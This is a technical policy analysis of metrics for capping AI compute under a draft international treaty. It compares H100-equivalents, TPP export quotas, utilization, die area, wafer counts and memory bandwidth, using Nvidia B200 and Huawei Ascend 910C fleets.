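An H100-equivalent is a chip's speed divided by that of an H100, and the result can depend on the number format. The MIRI draft uses FP16. Epoch AI uses FP8, except for the 910C, where it uses FP16 because that chip has no FP8. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* allows either FP8 or INT8 and counts 650,000 910Cs as 498,971 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each.

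| Conversion | 100,000 B200s | 100,000 Ascend 910Cs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (MIRI draft) | 252,500 | 78,800 | 3.2 |
| FP8, with FP16 for the 910C (Epoch AI) | 252,700 | 78,900 | 3.2 |
| FP8 or INT8 (ChinaTalk) | 252,700 | 76,800 | 3.3 |
| FP8 only | 252,700 | 0 | none |

For the reference fleets, the choice hardly matters as long as the rule allows for the 910C's missing format. Otherwise the Ascend fleet would count as zero, and China could build as many 910Cs as it liked.

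The choice matters more for chips with unusually fast FP4. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 teraFLOPs per second in FP16 "or" a TPP of 15,840. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s by the first measure and 3.4 by the second, so a government with 100,000 B300s could declare either 230,000 or 340,000 H100-equivalents under the draft's definition.

National totals are ambiguous without a stated number format. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited in a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, the country had 1,590,000 petaFLOPs per second of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure is for FP16, but only 0.8 million if it is for FP8.

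The unit is also a poor measure of inference capacity. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s in China as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, while noting that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model. This distortion matters less for a cap on training capacity than for a cap on AI capacity in general.

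### Quotas in TPP

The United States has already written national limits in TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", set them for countries that were neither close allies nor subject to the stricter rules for China. Each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. Larger purchases counted toward a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which the United States could double for governments that gave security assurances. Companies that passed a security review had separate, much larger limits.

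| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance per recipient | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 670 | Never enforced; rescission issued November 2026 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 19,750 | Same |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 15,800 | Same |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 126,600 | Same |
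| Computing access for Chinese companies through foreign data centers | 12 million | 760 | 300 | Issued November 2026 |

BIS chose the company limits by estimating how large a cluster frontier training would require and setting the limits about 12 months behind that. The Nvidia reference fleet, at 4 billion TPP, would have been just below the limit for the last quarter of 2026.

According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, exporters simply added up the TPP of each chip, leaving out any that had broken down or moved to another owner. For the yearly allowance, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) introduced a code for export filings and required recipients to notify BIS when they reached the limit.

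None of this was really tested, because in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury explained in its account of a Government Accountability Office decision. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 16, 2026, with the rescission to take effect on publication in the Federal Register.

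The same document introduced a new threshold measured in TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing access to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold also applies to several data centers that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. Exceeding it triggers a review but does not cap what a company may use. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case.

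Two administrations that disagreed about the diffusion rule both used TPP, which is good evidence that officials can work with it. It is weaker evidence that TPP would work in a treaty, because the United States chose the formula by itself and applied it to chips over which it claimed jurisdiction, and buyers certified their own totals. Huawei's domestic sales leave no export records for the United States to add up.

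### Why chips fall short of their peak

All these quotas count what chips could do under ideal conditions. Engineers measure what a training run achieves with model FLOP utilization (MFU):

**MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)**

The numerator is the useful arithmetic from the formula in the previous section. It excludes calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, so an operator cannot raise its MFU by doing unnecessary work.

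Some of the loss occurs inside the chip, where arithmetic units wait for data from memory, and more occurs between chips. In a typical run, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and works out its own corrections to the model. The groups must then combine these corrections before the next step, and the slowest group holds up the rest. Epoch AI notes that this overhead grows with the size of the cluster, a particular problem for Huawei because it needs about three times as many chips to reach the same peak.

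Hardware failures cause further losses. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. After a failure, the operator typically restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model and loses the work done since. Companies usually report MFU for the time a run is working, so a cluster with unreliable chips can have a respectable MFU and still take much longer to finish training.

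Software affects all of these losses because it divides the work among the chips and schedules calculations to overlap with communication. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Training software may not vary as much, but the test shows that a specification sheet can be a poor guide to performance.

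Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

### Utilization on Ascend and Nvidia chips

Ascend chips look better in Huawei's own papers. *Pangu Ultra* and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (both 2025) describe large models that the company trained entirely on these chips. The closest counterparts trained on Nvidia chips are Meta's Llama 3 and the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table gives commonly cited figures from these papers, which a negotiator would want to check against the originals.

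| Run | Chips | Model | MFU | Source of the MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion parameters, dense | just over 50% | Reported by Huawei |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | 405 billion, dense | 41% | Reported by Meta, for BF16 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion, 39 billion active | 30% | Reported by Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 35% of BF16 peak, 17% of FP8 peak | Calculated from chip-hours |

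A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 343 teraFLOPs per second per chip. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, so its MFU depends on which peak is used as the denominator. The H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, also had slower links, which probably reduced the result.

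On these numbers, MFU depends more on the type of model than on the manufacturer. Huawei's MFU fell from about 50 percent to 30 percent when it moved from a dense model to a mixture of experts, which has to send tokens back and forth between chips. The differences between Huawei and Nvidia on similar models are smaller, and Huawei's MFU is higher on dense models.

That lead is doubtful. Meta used twice as many chips and a model three times as large, and companies tend to publish their best results. The processors in the Pangu Ultra run also had 64 gigabytes of memory each, which matches the older Ascend 910B and not the 910C, and neither Nvidia run used the B200. Still, the papers show that Huawei's engineers can get reasonable utilization from several thousand Ascend chips, though they show less about what another company could achieve without Huawei's help.

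The evidence most often quoted against the 910C is a claim that DeepSeek researchers found it performs at 60 percent of an H100. McGuire repeats the claim in three versions: the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, the H100 is 60 percent better than the 910C, and the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H200. The second would put the 910C at 63 percent of an H100. The third is a different comparison, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but considerably faster memory. McGuire does not name a workload, but Tom's Hardware and others reported the claim as an inference result when it circulated in early 2025, so it is a poor basis for estimating training performance.

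DeepSeek's next flagship model may provide a better test, but the reports of its training on Ascend don't include a utilization figure to compare with these runs.

### The efficiency gap with delivered throughput

If both fleets train in BF16 and reach the same share of their peak, the efficiency gap of TPP is exactly 1, because each TPP point represents the same BF16 speed on either chip. Differences in utilization move the gap away from 1. The last row of the table shows the gap if the 60 percent claim is correct. A 910C has 79 percent of an H100's rating, so if it did 60 percent of the work, the H100 would do about 1.3 times as much work per TPP point.

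| Evidence for utilization | Efficiency gap of TPP | Efficiency gap of a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Equal MFU in BF16 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 and Pangu Ultra | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Pangu Ultra MoE | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 60 percent claim | 1.3 | 4.2 |

These estimates assume that the B200 and the 910C achieve about the same utilization as the chips in the original runs. The range for TPP is modest, and the evidence isn't good enough to establish whether the true figure is above or below 1. A chip count, by comparison, favors Nvidia by a wide margin in every row.

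FP8 training on the Nvidia side could push the gap for TPP close to 2, as it could for any bit-weighted count. Much of that theoretical doubling may disappear in practice, since the DeepSeek-V3 row already includes a good deal of FP8 training and its gap is only 1.2. But that is one run on chips with restricted links, and a B200 fleet might get more of the doubling.

### Choosing between the two

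Delivered throughput is closer than peak speed to what treaty negotiators would want to limit, since equal peak speeds mean little if one side's chips spend twice as long waiting. It also reflects software and reliability, which TPP does not measure. But it depends on the model, program and cluster as well as the chip. On the figures above, Ascend chips would be rated about 1.7 times as high if they were tested with a dense model rather than a mixture of experts.

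The test would also reward poor performance. A lower rating lets a state own more chips, so its engineers would have an incentive to run the benchmark with inefficient software, and a foreign inspector might not notice. Huawei currently wants to advertise high utilization to help sell its chips. If a treaty used its published utilization figures, Huawei would have a reason to publish lower ones or none.

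Even an honest measurement would go out of date. If the parties accepted the 60 percent claim and rated each 910C at 0.60 of an H100 instead of 0.79, China could match 100,000 B200s with about 421,000 910Cs instead of 320,000. If CANN later caught up with CUDA, China would have about 31 percent more training capacity than the Nvidia side without adding a chip. Epoch AI thinks such improvement is possible, because Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to find and fix the problems in Huawei's software.

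Peak ratings avoid most of these difficulties. They are usually public, they do not change when software improves, and an inspector who knows the model and number of the chips can calculate the total. But they rely on the manufacturer's claims. McGuire warns that Ascend chips may not reach their stated performance, and Nvidia's figures vary between versions of a chip. For example, the GB300's ratings imply 15 petaFLOPs per second in FP4, while Epoch AI gives 13.5 for the B300. The parties could settle such differences once for each type of chip by negotiating a table of ratings.

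Peak speed is therefore the better basis for the count, provided that the rule handles short formats better than TPP does. The parties can still use evidence about utilization when they set the size of each side's limit. At present, uncertainty about the number of chips would be a bigger problem. ChinaTalk puts China's total computing power, including rented capacity abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The top of that range is almost 2.7 times the bottom, a much wider spread than the utilization figures produce.

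## Chip counts, die area and wafers

A table of peak speeds still depends partly on manufacturers' claims. Inspectors could avoid relying on those claims by counting or measuring something physical, such as chips, the silicon inside them or the wafers it came from. But equal amounts of hardware can do very different amounts of computation.

### Packages or dies

Nvidia has twice changed what it counts as one chip. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 chip packages inside. In March 2025 it announced that the next rack, built around its Rubin chip, would be called NVL144, although that rack also holds 72 packages. The new name counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside each package. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, chief executive Jensen Huang explained that each Blackwell chip was really two dies. Nvidia later went back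 to counting packages and to the name NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported. A treaty that relied on the manufacturer's count would have recorded 144 chips for the rack in 2025 and 72 in 2026.

Engineers could defend counting either packages or dies. Nvidia describes the B200 as a "unified single GPU" because a very fast connection joins its two dies, and software treats them as one device. But a manufacturer makes the dies separately and decides how many to put in each package, so a limit on packages would encourage larger ones. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, puts the best version of Huawei's older Ascend 910B at 400 teraFLOPs per second in FP16. The 910C has two logic dies instead of one and is nearly twice as fast. A state that replaced 100,000 910Bs with the same number of 910Cs would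 almost double its training capacity, and its die count would double while its package count stayed the same.

For the reference fleets, the efficiency gap is 3.2 whether the count is of chips or logic dies, because both chips have two logic dies. The gap is wider for newer chips. A B200 is five times as fast as an Ascend 950DT in FP8, and Nvidia's announced training speed for Rubin in FP4 is 17.5 times that of the 950DT. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so one chip could soon contain much more silicon than it does now.

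A die count would need its own exclusions. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory contains several dies, and some chips have separate dies for input and output. Nvidia is moving those functions onto separate dies in Rubin, which would raise the chip's die count without adding arithmetic units.

### Die area

Measuring die area avoids counting small dies the same as large ones. Die area is the surface area of a piece of silicon, usually measured in square millimeters. The manufacturer fixes it in production, software updates cannot change it, and every die of the same design has the same dimensions. An inspector could therefore open a few chips, measure their dies and multiply the area per chip by the number of chips in the fleet. Outside analysts already learn a good deal by opening chips. For example, Epoch AI cites a teardown that traced the 910C's logic dies to TSMC and its memory to Samsung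 or SK Hynix.

Nvidia has not published the B200's die size. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* describes the dies only as "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Epoch AI puts that limit at roughly 850 square millimeters, and the H100's single die measures 814, so the table uses those two figures as the range for each B200 die. The 910C figures use Epoch AI's estimate of 665 square millimeters per die.

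| | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Logic area per chip | 1,628–1,700 mm² | about 1,330 mm² |
| Logic area of the reference fleet | 163–170 m² | 133 m² |
| Peak BF16 speed per chip | 2,500 teraFLOP/s | 780 teraFLOP/s |
| Peak BF16 speed per mm² | about 1.5 teraFLOP/s | 0.59 teraFLOP/s |

The efficiency gap for die area is therefore 2.5 to 2.6 if both fleets achieve the same share of their peak. Under the utilization estimates in the previous section, it could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.4. Area is fairer than a chip count only because the B200 contains more silicon than the 910C. If the parties set the cap at the total die area of the Nvidia fleet, China could own 122,000 to 128,000 910Cs, far short of the 320,000 it would need to match that fleet's speed.

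Part of the remaining gap comes from the process node. TSMC makes the B200 on its 4NP process, and SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process. According to Epoch AI, N+3 can fit 113 million transistors per square millimeter, while TSMC's process for Rubin can fit 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030.

The node explains only part of the difference in speed. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, or 122 to 128 million per square millimeter, which is at most 13 percent more than SMIC's figure of 113 million for N+3. Yet in FP8 the B200 is about 2.4 times as fast per square millimeter as the 950DT. The comparison understates the B200's density advantage, because SMIC's figure is what its process can print, while the B200's is an average across a real chip. Even so, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic circuits must account for much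 of the difference in speed.

Two older chips from TSMC's 7 nm generation show how much design can affect speed per unit of die area. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 teraFLOPs per second in FP16 on an 826-square-millimeter die, while Huawei's original Ascend 910 performs 320 on a 456-square-millimeter compute die. On paper, the Ascend is almost twice as fast per square millimeter. CSET notes that it fell short of the A100 in practice, and the Ascend's area figure excludes a separate input-output die. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat area as a measure of computing power, even when both sides use the same node.

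Die area also includes any cores that have been disabled. The first Ascend 910 models had 30 to 32 active processing cores, but the 910B has 20 to 25. CSET suggests that either defects at SMIC forced Huawei to disable some cores or Huawei designed a smaller die. If cores are disabled, an area cap would still count them against Huawei's limit, so a less reliable factory would leave Huawei with less computing power for the same area.

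### Performance density

American export law combines speed and area in a quantity called performance density, which it has used since 2023 to distinguish advanced chips from older ones:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the B200 has a performance density of about 24 and the 910C about 9.4. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls under the strictest controls. Because both reference chips have the same TPP per unit of BF16 speed, the ratio of their densities is also the ratio of the BF16 speeds they would provide for the same die area under an area cap.

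The word "applicable" limits the definition to logic dies with non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the surface of the silicon. CSET says in its guide to the export rules that this typically means nodes of 16 nm or below. The definition includes cache memory on a logic die but not separate memory stacks. The exporter has to include every chip on the same circuit board, so it cannot lower the total by splitting a processor into small packages.

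A treaty could borrow this definition, but excluding memory stacks would create a loophole. Nvidia is developing a custom base die for its memory stacks that takes over some control functions from the processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims this frees up 25 percent more area on the compute die. If an area cap exempted memory, the area used for these functions would stop counting once they moved to the base die, and Nvidia could fill the freed space with arithmetic units.

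An area cap would also create different incentives from US export rules. Adding silicon without adding speed lowers a chip's performance density, which can help it escape the export controls, but under an area cap the extra silicon would use up the owner's allowance.

### From wafers to finished chips

A wafer is the disc of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across, on which a factory prints many dies at once. A cap on wafers would limit production before anyone assembled a chip. To work out how many chips a wafer allowance permits, start with the number of complete dies that fit on the disc. Larger dies waste more space around the edge, and a common approximation allows for this:

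**Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. With a 3-millimeter margin around the wafer's edge, the formula gives 118 dies for the original Ascend 910. CSET used a more detailed calculator and got 120. The formula gives about 77 dies for the 910C and about 60 for the B200, if the B200's dies are the same size as the H100's.

If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the yield, or share of working dies, declines exponentially with area:

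**Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × A)**

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, and about 18 percent of the 910C's dies. Multiplying the number of dies by the yield and dividing by two gives the number of 910C chips, because each chip needs two good dies.

Suppose each side may use 10,000 wafers. The table assumes that 80 percent of the B200's dies work and varies the yield of the 910C. None of these yields are measured, and they ignore losses during packaging.

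| Assumed 910C yield | B200s produced | 910Cs produced | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240,000 | 308,000 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 240,000 | 231,000 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 240,000 | 154,000 | 5.0 |
| 18% | 240,000 | 69,000 | 11 |

The 18 percent row is probably too pessimistic, since Huawei can disable faulty cores and sell the rest of the die. The uncertainty is large even without that row. If the B200's yield were 60 percent instead of 80, every gap would be a quarter smaller. If Huawei lost one chip in five during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend production, and Nvidia lost none, every gap would be a quarter larger.

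The same model of chip can also use different numbers of wafers. A 910C with dies from TSMC may belong near the top of the table, while one with dies from SMIC may belong much lower. An inspector who opens the finished chip can identify the factory but cannot tell how many dies the factory discarded. A wafer cap would therefore need monitors or records at the factories.

A wafer cap would also favor smaller dies. About 137 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimeter dies fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI's example defect rate implies a yield of 35 percent. A wafer of 950DTs would then provide about 2.3 times as much TPP as a wafer of 910Cs, although performance density rises only from 9.4 to 10. Huawei could therefore build a much faster fleet under the cap with the redesigned chip, even though each 950DT is slower than a 910C on the export-control scale.

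Negotiators would have to decide which wafers to count. SMIC's most advanced lines also make processors for Huawei's phones, so a limit on their total output would restrict an ordinary consumer product. A limit on Chinese factories alone would miss wafers made abroad. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. A limit on new wafers would also not reduce the stock of chips either side already owns.

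### Whether the better node is an earned advantage

Washington could defend an area cap as equal treatment. Each side would get the same amount of silicon, and the side with better engineers would get more computing power from it. Treaties that limited nuclear missiles did not allow extra missiles to the side whose missiles were less accurate, so it is not obvious why a compute treaty should compensate a side for having less advanced chip factories.

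Beijing could reply that the United States helped cause SMIC's disadvantage. Epoch AI attributes that disadvantage largely to export controls on advanced lithography machines, and expects SMIC to remain at a 5 nm equivalent or worse until at least the end of the decade. An equal-area cap would build the effects of those controls into the treaty. It would also be awkward for Washington to call the advantage entirely American, since TSMC is a Taiwanese company.

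The American argument supports unequal limits on operations per second better than it supports an area cap. Unequal limits would fix the ratio of the two sides' computing power, while under an area cap that ratio would change, without either side's agreement, whenever one of them improved its chips. The United States would lose part of its advantage if SMIC caught up, and China would fall further behind if TSMC pulled ahead.

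### Correcting for the node

The parties could instead multiply each die's area by a factor for its process node. Transistor density is the obvious choice, because multiplying it by area gives an estimate of the number of transistors. US export law already uses this calculation, called the "approximated transistor count", to help factories identify customers who understate a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose it because a factory immediately knows which node it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

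BIS can tolerate a rough estimate of a chip's transistor count. It acknowledges that the estimate may be much higher than the true number, but if the estimate is below the legal threshold, the true number certainly is too. In a close case, the manufacturer can analyze the design file. Under a treaty cap, however, an overestimate would use up allowance that the owner was entitled to keep.

The parties might also disagree about transistor density. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimeter and the B200 has 122 to 128 million, although TSMC makes them on closely related processes. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that factories base their published performance and area figures on test chips they define themselves. SMIC would have a reason to choose a test chip that made its process look less dense.

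Node names are no better. In 2022, BIS defined advanced memory chips as those made at "18 nm half-pitch or below". In December 2024 it replaced that label with physical measurements from an industry roadmap, then found that real 18 nm chips did not match them. Six weeks later it raised the limit on memory cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. BIS could make this correction without anyone else's consent, as it could with the wording of TPP.

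Even if the two sides agreed on a transistor density, counting transistors would not be fair. At 113 million transistors per square millimeter, the 950DT would have about 90 billion transistors, compared with the B200's 208 billion. The B200 would still perform 2.2 times as many FP8 operations per transistor, only slightly less than its advantage per square millimeter. The estimate for the 950DT may be high, but the gap would disappear only if the true number were less than half as large. As Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Compare Chips* points out, extra transistors matter only if the chip can use them.

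Negotiators could choose a factor that equalized throughput, but they would have to calculate it from each chip's speed, so it would be simpler to count speed directly. Area would still be useful for checking speed ratings, because a chip with an unusually low declared speed for its size and node would deserve a closer look.

### Stacked dies

An area rule becomes ambiguous when logic dies are stacked. Huawei's LogicFolding technique bonds two layers of logic, first in phone chips and, according to Huawei's roadmap, in Ascend chips from 2030. Huawei calculates density from the footprint, the area the stack covers. By that measure, the density of its phone chips rises from 155 million transistors per square millimeter in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, mostly because some transistors are now in a second layer.

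A treaty that measured footprint would let a two-layer chip hold up to twice as much logic for the same counted area. Nvidia would probably benefit first, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip to use stacked logic in 2028. Feynman could have more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend.

The sensible rule is to add up the area of every logic layer in a stacked chip. The US definition appears to require this already, because it includes the area of all qualifying logic dies. Under a wafer cap, every layer would count automatically, since each uses silicon from a wafer. But an inspector could no longer measure a chip from above and would have to cut through a sample to count the layers.

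Memory would be harder to classify. Huawei also proposes bonding memory to the face of a logic die, which would let data move across the whole surface instead of only through the edges. The American rule excludes separate memory stacks, but it is unclear whether memory bonded this way would still count as separate. If it were exempt, a state could make its chips receive data much faster without using more of its area allowance.

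## Memory capacity and bandwidth

Faster memory is valuable because an accelerator's arithmetic units often sit idle, waiting for data. A cap on memory would therefore make a chip less useful to its owner, but how much less depends on the workload.

### Operations per byte

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves between memory and the processor. The roofline formula uses this number to find the highest speed a chip could reach:

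**Attainable throughput = the lesser of peak throughput and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

In BF16, a B200 needs about 313 operations per byte to reach its peak (2,500 teraFLOPs per second divided by 8 terabytes per second), and a 910C needs about 244. Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, limits workloads that fall below these ratios.

For a language model, intensity depends mostly on how many tokens the chip processes together. Take one block of parameters with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a plausible size for a large model. Each token requires 2 × 8,192² operations. The chip has to read the block once, and for each token it also reads 8,192 input numbers and writes 8,192 results. At two bytes per number, n tokens give:

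**Operations per byte = 8,192n ÷ (8,192 + 2n)**

When a chip processes a single token, it performs about 1 operation per byte moved to or from memory, because it fetches each two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. With 8,192 tokens, the ratio is about 2,700 operations per byte, because the chip uses each parameter 8,192 times after fetching it once.

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | B200 (teraFLOP/s) | Ascend 910C (teraFLOP/s) | B200 ÷ 910C |
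|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 254 | 102 | 2.5 |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 2,500 | 780 | 3.2 |

When generating one token at a time, a B200 runs at 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. A B200 is equivalent to 2.5 of Huawei's chips when memory bandwidth limits speed and 3.2 when arithmetic does.

These speeds are upper limits. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers that if a real model falls short of the roofline, the software probably needs more work.

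Large-batch training usually belongs in the bottom row because the developer has the whole training text in advance, so each chip can process thousands of tokens together. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out that some steps still depend on memory, including attention (comparing tokens with one another) and updating the parameters. They consider bandwidth per gigabyte important for these steps. The B200 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, while the 910C takes 40.

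A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token it writes for a single user, the chip has to read every active parameter. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from a venture capital firm, puts the work at one or two operations per byte read for small batches, compared with the 200 to 300 that chips are designed for. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters occupies 70 gigabytes, so memory bandwidth limits a B200 to at most 114 tokens per second for a single user and a 910C to at most 46, however fast their arithmetic units are.

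Operators reduce the memory reading needed per token by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But every conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chip reads again for each new token. In a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token in 16 bits. A conversation of 262,000 tokens would need 86 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters take up in 8 bits. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably, but serving more users at once doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chip reads per token.

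### Capacity and bandwidth on two Huawei chips

Memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model, and bandwidth limits how fast they can run it. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, fits on four B200s or six 910Cs at one byte per parameter, not counting caches. Training takes more memory because the chips also store gradients and running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which raises the minimum to 56 B200s or 84 910Cs.

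Both numbers are tiny compared with a fleet of 100,000 chips. A cap on total memory capacity would therefore not prevent either reference fleet from training a model of this size, and would mainly be another limit on how many chips each side could own. Capacity is a tighter constraint on small clusters, including any that a state might try to hide.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT, which share a compute die, show what happens when bandwidth changes and arithmetic does not.

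| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed | 1,000 teraFLOP/s | 1,000 teraFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 625 | 250 |
| Highest speed at 2 operations per byte | 3.2 teraFLOP/s | 8 teraFLOP/s |
| Highest speed at 400 operations per byte | 640 teraFLOP/s | 1,000 teraFLOP/s |

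Under a cap on operations per second, a state could exchange 100,000 950PRs for 100,000 950DTs and generate tokens up to 2.5 times as fast without using any more of its allowance. Under a bandwidth cap, it could exchange 100,000 950DTs for 250,000 950PRs, which together have 2.5 times the peak arithmetic, and train up to 2.5 times as fast if its software kept the intensity above 625 operations per byte. That threshold is harder to reach than the 950DT's, but large matrix multiplications can exceed it comfortably. A memory capacity cap would barely distinguish the two chips, since it would allow 112,500 950PRs in place of 100,000 950DTs.

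Huawei probably split the 950 into two versions because it had too little HBM for all its chips, rather than to give customers a choice. Epoch AI thinks the company put more readily available memory on the 950PR to save its limited HBM for the 950DT.

### What Epoch AI and MIRI are trying to limit

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) is a measure of inference capacity that takes memory into account. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced it in November. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, and the score depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity,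 memory bandwidth, the links between chips and support for short number formats.

The index shows much larger differences between chips than a count of operations does. It rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times an H200, although the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast in FP8. This is probably partly because a model's parameters take up a fixed amount of memory, and only the remainder can hold caches. If the parameters took 100 gigabytes per chip, an H200 would have 41 gigabytes left and a GB300 would have about 180, so the GB300 would have more than four times the room for users' caches with only twice the memory.

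The same difference appears in global totals. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. iXBT reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic.

Some Huawei chips rank differently by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. An H100 is almost twice as fast as a 950DT in FP8, but the 950DT has more bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35) and much more memory capacity. The 950PR is faster than the 910C at arithmetic if the 910C has to work in 16 bits, but it has half the bandwidth. Links and number formats could change the order again under the full index.

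The IPI would be hard to write into a treaty. It is calculated from specifications and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The score also depends on the workload. A treaty based on much shorter conversations would give less weight to memory, and each side would favor the workload that gave its own chips lower scores.

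Scher and colleagues weigh memory differently in the MIRI draft. They acknowledge that HBM is important in training but say that it matters less overall than operations per second, so they define computing capacity in H100-equivalents. This is reasonable because they want to stop anyone from training more capable models, and large-batch training depends mainly on arithmetic. Epoch AI's index measures how much work finished models can do. A government worried about millions of AI agents working for its rival would have good reason to prefer the index.

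The draft counts memory in one place, a limit of 1,280 gigabytes (the memory of 16 H100s) on any cluster outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues set this limit to prevent a state from spreading a forbidden run across many small clusters.

Reinforcement learning weakens the case for ignoring bandwidth, even in a treaty that limits only training. In the example in the training operations section, a model wrote ten tokens for every one it trained on. If each chip wrote 32 answers at a time and both stages followed the roofline figures above, a B200 would spend about 97 percent of its time writing. The real share is likely to be lower, because developers can use much larger batches when no user is waiting for the answers. But training will depend more on memory as developers move more of it into reinforcement learning.

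### Which fleet a memory cap favors

The Nvidia reference fleet has a total memory bandwidth of 800 petabytes per second, and the Ascend fleet has 320. With peak BF16 speed as the measure of training throughput, the efficiency gaps are:

**Capacity: (2,500 ÷ 780) ÷ (192 ÷ 128) ≈ 2.1**

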